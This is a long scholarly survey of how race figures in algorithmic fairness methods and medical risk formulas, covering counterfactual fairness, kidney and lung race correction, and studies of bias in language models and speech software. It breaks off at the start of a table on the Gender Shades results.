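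The dispute has also reached US politics. On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, that criticised an exhibition on race and sculpture at the Smithsonian American Art Museum for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality. The order quoted the museum's words "Race is a human invention" and instructed the Vice President to seek the removal of "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian's museums. It did not define race, cite any genetic evidence or cover algorithms. The museum's phrase leaves out the clusters that interest Spencer, but it fairly describes the one-drop rule and the line the Supreme Court drew in 1923.

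### Counterfactual fairness

Some critics think that fairness researchers have taken a side in this dispute without noticing. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make the charge most directly. Their target is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed as an alternative to comparing error rates between groups. A model is fair to a person, on this standard, if it would have made the same prediction had that person belonged to a different group. Formally:

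P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the person's recorded race, a is its actual value, and a′ is some other race. X stands for everything else on record, such as test scores. U stands for background factors that nothing else in the model influences. The arrow in A←a′ means "set race to a′". Both sides of the equation describe the same person, whose actual race is a. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y.

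Checking the equation requires a causal model, a set of equations for how race and the background factors produce the data. Suppose an admissions test score equals 160 − 6A + U. Students in group 1 (A = 1) lose six points because of worse schools, and U is everything else that affects the score. A student in group 1 scores 158.

1. Work out the background factor from the facts: 158 = 160 − 6 + U, so U is 4.
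2. Change A from 1 to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate the score, which is now 164.

A law school that admits everyone above 160 rejects the real student but would have admitted the counterfactual one, so it fails the test. If it selected on U instead, it would treat both students alike.

Kusner and colleagues applied this idea to 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They assumed that a student's earlier grades, entrance test score and first-year law grades all depend on race, sex and an unobserved quantity, "knowledge". They then predicted first-year grades from estimated knowledge alone. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every input, including race and sex.

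By definition, the method holds fixed only what race does not cause, which is why the student's score rose from 158 to 164 in the example. Critics often describe it as changing a person's race and nothing else, and Kasirzadeh and Smart write that it assumes a person's other features stay the same. That description better fits simpler tests, such as editing the race field in a loan application and running the model again.

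### Does the method assume biology?

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue by elimination from three views of race: that it is biological, that it does not exist, and that it is a social construct. They argue that counterfactual fairness cannot work if races don't exist. They also think it fits badly with constructionism, which keeps the concept of race to fight injustice and so may not allow researchers to vary race outside that context. They conclude that "perhaps" only a biological view remains.

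This argument is too quick, because citizenship is clearly a social construct and it still makes sense to ask whether an officer would have let a traveller through had she been a citizen. The list also omits Hardimon's and Spencer's thin biological concepts of race. These are no more useful to the method than scepticism, because a bank's treatment of an applicant rarely depends on genetic clusters.

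The law school model gives "knowledge" the same distribution in every racial group, and Kusner and colleagues attribute bias in the scores to social factors. This suggests that they do not see race as biological, since someone who believed in innate racial differences in ability would have built a different model.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a more serious objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. To measure the effect of race the way an experimenter measures the effect of a drug, a researcher must compare two people who are identical except for race. But in the United States race affects prenatal care, neighbourhood, schooling and much else, so no such pair exists. Researchers can avoid this problem only by reducing race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. If race is a system of social meanings, that reduction is a mistake about what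 race is.

Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking for the effect of a country being Germany instead of Uruguay. Once history, institutions, language and culture are treated as separate factors, no "Germanness" is left to have an effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal diagrams in which sex or race is a separate node with arrows to other features. They welcome the way diagrams push researchers to state their theory of society, but they think making sex or race a separate node assumes the wrong theory.

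Mossé and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of changing a job applicant's race from Black to white while keeping the name Jamal and a degree from Howard, a historically Black university. The name and degree would then mean something different to an employer. If the researcher changes them too, it is hard to say what else should change, because an applicant who had been white from birth might never have applied for the job.

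Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes. Each might be possible, but nobody could make them all at once. For example, randomising the names on job applications changes how employers perceive applicants' race.

### Race as a bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, offer a general method for studying race. They treat race as a set of elements, some of which a researcher can vary, rather than a single unchangeable essence. One kind of study exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response. Another compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element, such as skin tone.

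In the best-known cue experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Names work as cues because some are closely associated with race. In their lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) report that about 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black and 98% of those with the surname Yoder are white.

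Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments varying one racial cue, such as the name on a job application, can reveal discrimination, but not that they isolate the effect of race. Changing one element of race tells a researcher about the whole only if that element would have the same effect without the others. A Black-sounding name puts an employer off because of everything else that blackness means in the United States. In a society without racial hierarchy, the same name might have no effect.

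This objection is correct, but it weakens the experiment less than it seems to. The experiment measures how employers behave in society as it exists, including whether they call back fewer applicants named Lakisha than applicants named Emily. The objection would matter more for predicting the effect of, say, closing the income gap between Black and white Americans, because closing it could change what race means.

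Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects to the bundle view on different grounds, arguing that it does not explain why the experimenters chose the names they did. They chose names because employers would infer the applicant's race from them, which makes a name a signal of race rather than a part of it.

To show that this is compatible with constructionism, Weinberger borrows an example that Kohler-Hausmann used against counterfactual tests. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes, and everyone else must step off the pavement to let them pass. Being a Royal is a social status and involves more than wearing a cape. But a researcher can still put a cape on a commoner and see whether people step aside. If they do, they treat Royals differently from commoners. The test does not assume any biological difference between the two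 groups, though it cannot show how Royals came to power or whether the custom is wrong.

Mossé and colleagues offer a more formal solution, in which race relates to features such as ancestry, appearance and social position roughly as red relates to crimson and scarlet. An object can't change from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but its redness can still be why a trained bird pecks at it. Likewise, changing someone's race always means changing some of the features that make it up. Researchers must then specify which features change, and their choice can affect whether they conclude that discrimination occurred.

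A causal model can represent race as a social construct, so these methods do not have to presuppose that race is biological. Kohler-Hausmann's argument still leaves researchers to choose which comparison to make, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. Weinberger discusses a legal case about a man fired for being married to a man. Comparing him with a woman married to a man, who would have kept the job, suggests sex discrimination, while comparing him with a woman married to a woman, who would also have lost it, suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Choosing the right comparison requires a view of what sex is and why the law protects it, and the same is true of race.

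### Fixed does not mean biological

Hanna and colleagues make a broader charge, which also applies to ordinary group comparisons. They say that fairness research treats race as a "fixed attribute", as though racial categories marked natural and objective differences. Treating race as fixed is different from treating it as natural. Birthplace is fixed for life, and so is caste in many societies, but neither is a biological trait. A researcher who gives each defendant one racial label assumes only that the label stays the same during the analysis.

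Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner in which people's recorded race changed after they went to prison or lost a job. Other sociologists have attributed this result to measurement error, as Benthall and Haynes acknowledge. If the changes are real, the race recorded after an arrest could partly be an effect of the arrest. This would be a problem for a test of COMPAS whether or not the researcher believed race was biological.

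A more reliable sign of a biological assumption is a step in the method that would make no sense if race were only a social status. Demographic parity has no such step, because it compares selection rates without explaining them. Counterfactual fairness requires race to have effects, but a social status can have effects too. Some medical formulas do include such a step, having adjusted patients' results by race on the theory that Black and white bodies differ.

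The stronger part of the complaint is that a paper reporting "the effect of race" on health or crime, without mentioning how society treats racial groups, encourages readers to look for a biological cause. Hanna and colleagues warn that policymakers who make this mistake will choose the wrong remedies. This risk of reification can arise even when the researcher is a committed constructionist.

### The dilemma of using racial categories

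Benthall and Haynes think that the designers of automated systems face a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn from the records of an unequal society and reproduce the inequality, but one that uses racial categories to correct the inequality reifies those categories by treating a status that people imposed as a fact about each individual.

The danger of ignoring race is better documented than the danger of reinforcing belief in it. COMPAS did not use race, yet its error rates differed by race, and ProPublica could discover this only by adding racial labels. The claim that a fairness test strengthens people's belief in race is plausible, but Benthall and Haynes support it with theory and history rather than measurements.

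Their way out is to let software find the groups. They propose unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data without labels to copy. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Describe each person by a list of yes-or-no features related to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the lists for everyone in each neighbourhood, and scale the totals so that large and small neighbourhoods are comparable.
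3. Find the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. Score each person on that combination, and divide people into two groups at some cut-off.
5. Use the groups as A in an ordinary fairness test.

If dark-skinned renters with Caribbean parents live apart from light-skinned homeowners with American parents, the program should find that division without a label for either group. A second version uses social networks instead of neighbourhoods and looks for the features that divide people into separate circles of friends. The groups could change as segregation changed, and they might reveal a form of segregation that no census records.

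Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system, and they acknowledge that its groups might not resemble races. The largest difference between neighbourhoods could be wealth. People also have to choose the features the program uses. Someone has to decide to include skin colour but not eye colour, and would probably do so by thinking about race.

Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but raise three objections to the proposed solution. The most basic is that race already affects people's lives as a social fact, and measuring something else does not change that. For example, a police officer who stops a dark-skinned lawyer in a wealthy white suburb sees a Black driver, but a fairness test based on computed groups could wrongly count her with her white neighbours because of her income, education and home ownership.

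Another objection is that residential segregation is only one form of racial inequality. Groups that describe housing well may be of little use for studying courts, schools or employers, where race operates differently. The network version partly answers this objection, but a researcher would still need to show that friendship patterns matter to a judge.

Finally, they expect people to interpret race-like groups as race, whatever the designers call them. Customers of DNA-testing companies already interpret their ancestry results as race, despite geneticists' warnings. If a bank sorted its applicants into "segregation group 1" and "segregation group 2", its staff would probably soon call the groups Black and white.

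Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories for describing inequality if researchers explain where the categories came from and which aspect of race they are measuring. Using the categories this way still risks reification, but it lets a researcher record the lawyer's race as the police officer perceives it.

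## The view that race or ancestry belongs in medical prediction

Medicine is one of the few fields where scholars openly argue that a formula should use race as an input. The economist Manski makes the case most directly in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022). Doctors had long agreed that a risk estimate should use every easily observed fact that improves it. Manski sees no reason to make an exception for race, and argues that leaving it out would harm patients of all races.

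However, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools.

### Why leaving race out can worsen decisions

Manski compares two probabilities of disease. The first is the probability among patients who share the facts a doctor always uses, such as age and blood pressure. The second is the probability among patients who also share one more fact, in this case race. A doctor who knows a patient's race can ignore it, so knowing it cannot make the best available decision worse. It improves the decision whenever it moves the patient's probability of disease across the threshold for treatment.

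Suppose a preventive drug is worth taking only for people with more than a 10% chance of disease. A clinic sees patients with two kinds of medical chart, and equal numbers of Black and white patients have each kind.

| Chart | Risk for Black patients | Risk for white patients | Average risk | Decision without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 12% | 6% | 9% | Treat nobody |
| More serious | 16% | 8% | 12% | Treat everybody |

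A doctor who uses race treats all of the Black patients and none of the white ones. If the doctor goes by the average instead, Black patients with the milder chart miss a drug that would have been worth taking, and white patients with the more serious chart take one that isn't worth its side effects.

We can measure the loss by counting 1 point for each person treated who would otherwise have fallen ill and subtracting 0.1 for every person treated. Treating 100 Black patients with the milder chart would have gained 12 − 10 = 2 points. Treating 100 white patients with the more serious chart gains 8 − 10 = −2 points, so it would have been better not to treat them.

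Both groups lose in this clinic because the average falls below the threshold for one chart and above it for the other. If every patient had the milder chart, only Black patients would lose. Mathematically, dropping race cannot raise the total benefit, but whether it harms every race depends on who the patients are.

Manski answers four objections to using race in medical prediction. Some critics say that race is a social construct, and Manski replies that a formula can use race whether or not it is one. Doctors similarly ask about breast cancer in a woman's family without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. Others want a plausible causal link between race and the disease, but Manski argues that prediction needs only a statistical association. A third objection is that race-based estimates increase inequality, and Manski replies that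 a doctor who does the best for each patient is not treating anyone unfairly. The last is that some patients may take offence. Manski knows of no research on how many Americans would, or on whether they would still object if the health benefit were large.

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) extend the model to include the illness that racism can cause long before people see a doctor. Society can prevent disease in a first period by addressing its social causes, and doctors treat those who are ill in a second. This extension does not change the doctor's best treatment rule. They quote a critic, Briggs, who accepts that good decisions require every relevant variable but doubts that race is like the others, because it stands in for many things at once, most of them probably social. Briggs also does not trust medicine to use race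 without bias.

### How much race adds

The benefit of including race is often small. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues took established risk models for three diseases and made race-free versions by averaging each person's predictions over the racial groups. They compared the decisions based on both versions, scoring them much as in the clinic example.

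| Disease | People who get the same recommendation either way | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The race-free predictions were quite inaccurate for some groups. For example, they understated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer. But most people's risk was far enough from the treatment threshold that the error did not change their recommendation. Those whose recommendation did change were close to the threshold, where treatment does about as much good as harm.

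Using race matters more when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, which lower cholesterol, using race would add about 80 points per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533. Some of those who miss out under such a limit would have benefited a lot, so ranking them wrongly is harmful. Coots and colleagues assumed that the original race-based models were accurate, which favours using race. They also did not retrain the race-free models with substitutes such as neighbourhood deprivation, which might have closed some of the gap.

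Diabetes screening gives a similar result. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, compared two models that used age and body mass index, one of which also used race. Current guidelines recommend a blood test for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. The model without race missed some Asian people above that level and recommended tests for some white people below it. Even so, 94% of people got the same advice from both models, and adding race increased the total benefit by only 0.2%. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) puts the gain from using race at about $1.60 per white person, mostly from avoiding unnecessary tests, and at almost nothing for Black and Hispanic people.

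Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how much race improves a prediction depends on what else the model includes. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that including race made almost no difference. Given one woman who developed advanced cancer and one who did not, the model gave the first woman the higher risk 68.2% of the time with race and 67.7% without it. Race made more difference in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, where 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years. Dropping race would have understated a typical Black patient's risk by about three percentage points.

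The largest recent change is in predicting heart disease in the general population, where the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations leave out race and can use a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area instead. A review by Coots and colleagues cites an estimate that the switch would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than white adults. The old equations overstated risk for every racial group, so many of these people may not have needed the drugs, and their loss of eligibility may not be the harm Manski predicted. A better set of medical variables can also matter more than race. The model in *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, built for people with type 2 diabetes, outperformed PREVENT even without race.

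### When race makes a prediction worse

Manski's proof assumes that the formula predicts illness accurately. Many medical models instead predict something that hospitals record, such as spending or admissions. If doctors used to send too many sick Black patients home, a model trained to predict admissions will use race to repeat the mistake.

This may have happened in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a 2026 study of emergency department records. With race as an input, the model identified fewer of the Black and Hispanic patients who were later admitted. Removing race may not solve the problem. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) warn in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that biased historical data continue to influence a model after its designers delete the race column.

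Manski accepts that a model can have the wrong target and agrees that the target should be fixed first. The standard example is a commercial program that predicted patients' future costs to find those who needed extra care. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, and Coots and colleagues note in their review that Black patients at the program's cut-off had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Manski's point about the target is a good reply to critics who treat the race variable as the only source of bias, but it means that his conclusion holds only for models with a sound target.

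The race label can also be wrong. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes answering "Black, White, or other?" on a heart-risk calculator after a visit, sometimes by guessing. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that health records often disagree with patients' own answers, most of all for people who identify as Hispanic. A formula built on self-reported race may be inaccurate when a doctor guesses the patient's race.

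Other critics worry about what doctors learn from race-based formulas. The EduLedger quotes David Jones, a historian of medicine, who says the practice "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real". There is some evidence that essentialism harms patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which half of a sample of white medical students and trainee doctors endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. The experiment did not test whether race-based formulas had caused the beliefs. Nobody seems to have measured that effect, so it is hard to weigh against the small gains that Coots and colleagues found.

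### Prediction, genes and ancestry

People on both sides often merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that race predicts disease, that it does so because of genes, and that genetic ancestry would predict disease better than race does.

Race can predict an outcome for reasons unrelated to genes. In the hospital data behind an American Heart Association score for heart failure, Black patients were less likely to die in hospital than white patients. One possible explanation in Coots and colleagues' review is that patients who already had a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted to the cardiology ward, and fewer Black patients had one. The Black patients admitted there may therefore have been unusually well cared for. A hospital that mostly treats poor patients might see the opposite pattern, and the score could then underestimate its Black patients' risk.

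This is a problem for Manski's claim that causes do not matter. A statistical association is enough to predict outcomes for patients like those in the original data. But a hospital with different patients can't tell whether the formula will still work without some idea of why the association exists.

To show that genes are responsible, researchers need to find the genes, and for kidney disease they have partly done so. Some variants of the APOL1 gene raise the risk and are common among people with recent West African ancestry. *Association between estimated time with low glomerular filtration rate* lists them among the possible reasons why kidney disease progresses faster in Black children, along with conditions before birth, poverty and the environment. Most Black Americans do not have the high-risk combination, so a doctor can learn more about that risk from an APOL1 test than from race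 or an ancestry percentage.

Whether ancestry predicts better than race depends on what causes the difference in disease risk. If the cause is a set of unknown genes that vary with ancestry, an estimate of ancestry from DNA should do better, because it distinguishes between a Black patient with 40% African ancestry and one with 90%. If the cause is how landlords, employers and doctors treat Black people, a patient's race may do better, since a DNA test does not measure that treatment. Manski expects race to become unnecessary once doctors have good measures of both genes and surroundings.

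### Race correction in kidney tests

The kidney formula is the best-known case of race correction, and it tests all three claims. Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so a high level suggests they are filtering poorly. Laboratories convert the level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has an eGFR of about 100.

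In the studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other people whose kidneys worked equally well. The designers of the 2009 CKD-EPI equation therefore increased every Black patient's result. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

ConsultantLive puts the increase from race-based equations at about 16–18%, but in this equation it is always 15.9%. Laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else (HCPLive, 2026).

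A 54-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an eGFR of about 18 without the last term, but 20.9 if his record says he is Black. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A white man with these results qualifies now, while a Black man has to get sicker until his result without the multiplier falls to 17.3, since 17.3 × 1.159 is 20. If that result dropped by three points a year, a white patient with the same blood tests would start building up time about 11 months earlier.

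The race label alone could give Marisol, the hypothetical Dominican immigrant, an eGFR of 18 at one hospital and 20.9 at another on the same day, if the second recorded her as Black and the first did not.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race. Its designers deleted the multiplier and refitted all the other numbers. The results for the 54-year-old man compare as follows.

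| Equation | If Black | If not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| 2021 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

The new equation gives the man a result below 20 whatever his race. It makes him look sicker than the old equation did if he is Black, and healthier if he is not.

### Was the multiplier accurate?

News reports, such as one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), often say that the old formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Coots and colleagues object in their review that the formula was largely accurate and that race-free estimates typically make Black patients look sicker than they are. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, who designed the 2021 equation, compared both kinds of estimate with direct measurements of kidney function in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), and their results support part of each account.

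| Equation | Typical error for Black people | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2009 equation overstated Black people's kidney function, but deleting its race multiplier, as some hospitals did before 2021, made the error larger. The replacement equation understates Black people's kidney function by about as much as the 2009 equation overstated it, and it is less accurate for everyone else. By Manski's standard, then, including race improved the estimate.

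An estimate of kidney function that is too low can help a patient join the transplant list sooner but cause other harms. Manski and colleagues mention metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid giving to people with weak kidneys. Race-adjusted estimates had helped more Black patients get it. Low estimates could also lead doctors to reduce chemotherapy doses or turn away Black people who want to donate a kidney. Despite these concerns, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called in June for pharmacists and doctors to use race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

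None of this shows that genes explain the difference in creatinine. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. Hsu, Yang and colleagues tested it in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021), a study of 1,248 adults with kidney disease. Accounting for body composition did not remove the difference. They also tried replacing race with genetic ancestry:

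- With neither race nor ancestry, the formula understated Black participants' kidney function by 4.0 points.
- With race, the error was 1.1 points.
- With genetic ancestry instead of race, it was 1.3 points.
- With cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and neither race nor ancestry, it was 0.3 points.

Genetic ancestry therefore did no better than self-reported race. This is weak evidence about the cause, because race and African ancestry overlap so much in the United States that either can stand in for the other. The cystatin C result is more useful because measuring this second substance in the blood made race unnecessary, which is how Manski hoped the dispute would end. The cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test, and fewer laboratories run it routinely.

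### What followed for transplant patients

OPTN, the network that runs the US transplant system, banned race-based kidney formulas on 27 July 2022. On 5 January 2023 it began to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost because of them. According to SRTR, the registry of US transplant data, a hospital has to document that a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race-based formula and would have been 20 or lower without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

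HealthDay (2026) reports that Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates. According to Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), more than 21,000 of the candidates had regained waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The race-neutral policy was associated with 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study had no randomised comparison group, so other changes in the transplant system could explain some of the increase.

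*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* follows 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 regained waiting time, including one who regained 21 years, and another 104 had no laboratory record to support their claim. Nationally, CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a waiting-time change in the first year. Boston Medical Center, where some of the study's authors work, notes that transplant centres have applied the policy inconsistently. McGovern (2026) writes in *From Equation to Equity* that hospitals have also been uneven in adopting the 2021 equation.

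OPTN could not have repaired the harm without racial labels. Its rule covers only candidates listed in its computer system as Black or African American. If a laboratory treated Marisol as Black but the transplant hospital registered her as Hispanic, the old formula would have put her further back in the queue and the rule would not have covered her.

### Race correction in lung tests

In a lung function test, a patient blows into a tube, and a doctor compares the volume of air with the normal value for someone of that age, sex and height. For decades the normal value also depended on race, and was about 10–15% lower for Black patients than for white ones. The American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral standard in 2023.

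This use of race differs from the one Manski defends. The kidney formula estimates a quantity that researchers can check by direct measurement, while the lung formula is used to set the standard for healthy lung function. Manski and colleagues call this practice "race-norming" and treat it as separate from using race to predict illness. If Black people on average have smaller lung volumes partly because more of them grew up near busy roads or in damp housing, a lower standard makes the damage look normal. But if the cause is harmless, such as a different ratio of leg length to trunk length, a single standard will label some healthy people as ill. Researchers still disagree about how much each kind of cause contributes.

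Suppose the normal volume for men of a certain age and height is 4.5 litres if they are white and 3.9 if they are Black, and the race-neutral figure is 4.2. A result below 80% of normal counts as impaired.

| Patient | Volume | Race-specific result | Race-neutral result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 3.3 litres | 85%, normal | 79%, impaired |
| White man | 3.5 litres | 78%, impaired | 83%, normal |

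In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), Diao, He and colleagues estimated how the race-neutral standard would affect the whole US population. The number of Black people classified as having one broad type of lung impairment would rise by 141%, and the number of white people would fall by 69%. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $500 million for white veterans.

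Race-neutral lung tests can also harm Black patients, because a diagnosis of impaired lungs can disqualify someone from jobs such as firefighting and make surgeons less willing to operate. In an experiment by Bonner, Wakeam and colleagues, surgeons read about a Black patient with lung cancer, and those who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing part of the lung, which is often the best chance of a cure. A white man whose result changes from impaired to normal may lose his disability payment but become eligible for the operation.

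The two standards predicted symptoms, hospital visits and deaths about equally well in Diao and colleagues' data. So the argument that race improves predictions is very weak for lungs, though it has some merit for creatinine.

Genetic ancestry carries some information about lung volume. Kumar, Seibold and colleagues found in *Genetic Ancestry in Lung-Function Predictions* (2010) that among people who identified as Black, those with more African ancestry tended to have smaller volumes. Using ancestry instead of race would have changed the severity rating of about 4–5% of participants with asthma. But people with more African ancestry tend to have darker skin and may face more discrimination, so this pattern may not be genetic.

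### Language models and race-based medicine

Doctors and patients now also ask medical questions of language models, which were trained partly on textbooks and articles written when race correction was standard. Young and Matthews recount that in 2023 researchers asked four commercial models nine questions about racial misconceptions in medicine, five times each. All four models repeated some debunked claims, and their answers varied between runs. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

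Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) quantified the problem in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients, each with an age, a sex, a creatinine level and a race (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate every patient's kidney function. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 equation to these estimates to find the multiplier for Black patients.

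| Source | Multiplier | What an eGFR of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4's multiplier is so close to the 2009 one that the model had probably learned the old equation. Claude's is closer to the 1.212 in an even older formula. These figures are therefore clearer evidence of outdated medicine than of any general view that races differ biologically. In a similar test of lung capacity, GPT-4's estimates were 0.16 litres lower for Black women than for white women, but only 0.01 litres lower for Black men than for white men. Han and colleagues published in 2026 but tested model versions from 2023 and 2024.

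In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes about who gets which disease. They had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of imaginary US patients across 18 conditions, then compared the patients' races with real statistics. In the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high for o3-mini and 31 points too high for DeepSeek-R1. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

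Docking and colleagues did not test whether the models treat race as biological. A model could exaggerate the share of Black patients with high blood pressure while attributing the difference entirely to poverty. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but cited no figures. The models may have chosen the most typical patient every time, which would turn a modest difference between groups into a very large one.

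The same caution applies to *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk* (Chan and Kwek, 2025), a small pilot in which a ChatGPT model usually rated Black patients as at higher risk of heart disease than white patients. Black Americans do have higher rates of heart disease on average, so the ratings could be correct about the population. They become a medical error if the model overstates the difference or gives a false reason for it.

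In the broadest recent test, which looked at treatment, Young and Matthews gave cases of patients in pain to 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They changed only the patient's race and sex, stating the race in some versions and hinting at it with a name in others. In the main study, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain differed by less than one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and a smaller study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended opioids.

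These pain treatment results are encouraging, but a model that treats pain equally across races could still use the 2009 kidney equation. No published test seems to have repeated the kidney question on the newest flagship models. In the pain study, recommendations varied far more by model than by the patient's race. One system recommended the high opioid dose for white male patients in 6% of its responses, while another recommended it for the same patients in 93%.

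## The view that tests should measure observable differences

On the observable-difference view, a fairness test should record whatever the automated system or the person discriminating responds to. A system can treat racial groups differently without using a race variable or any theory of race. A camera records the light that skin reflects, and transcription software processes sound. Similarly, an employer sorting job applications may have little beyond a name from which to infer an applicant's race.

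In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five companies' transcription software on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the software got about 35 words in every 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Errors were more common for Black speakers who used more features of African American English, so an average for all Black speakers overstates the problem for some and understates it for others.

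Language models can also respond to dialect when the prompt doesn't mention race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models a defendant's words and asked for a verdict. The models returned guilty verdicts in 69% of cases when the words were in African American English and 62% when they were in standard American English. But when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly gave positive descriptions. A test that only swapped the word "Black" for "white" could have missed the bias.

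### Gender Shades

Much of the field's interest in skin tone goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that label a face as male or female. Earlier tests had provided little evidence about Black people. One compared "Caucasian" with "non-Caucasian" faces and found no effect of ethnicity. A US government test used country of origin instead, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

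Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race partly because people in the same racial category can look very different. Photographs of light-skinned Black Americans would count as Black faces in a racial audit but would not show how a program handles darker skin. They still considered racial labels suitable for data such as criminal records.

The existing collections of faces were too unbalanced for the test. In two that the researchers examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so they built a new collection from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker. With only two groups, an error of one point on the scale would usually leave a person in the same group.

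| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
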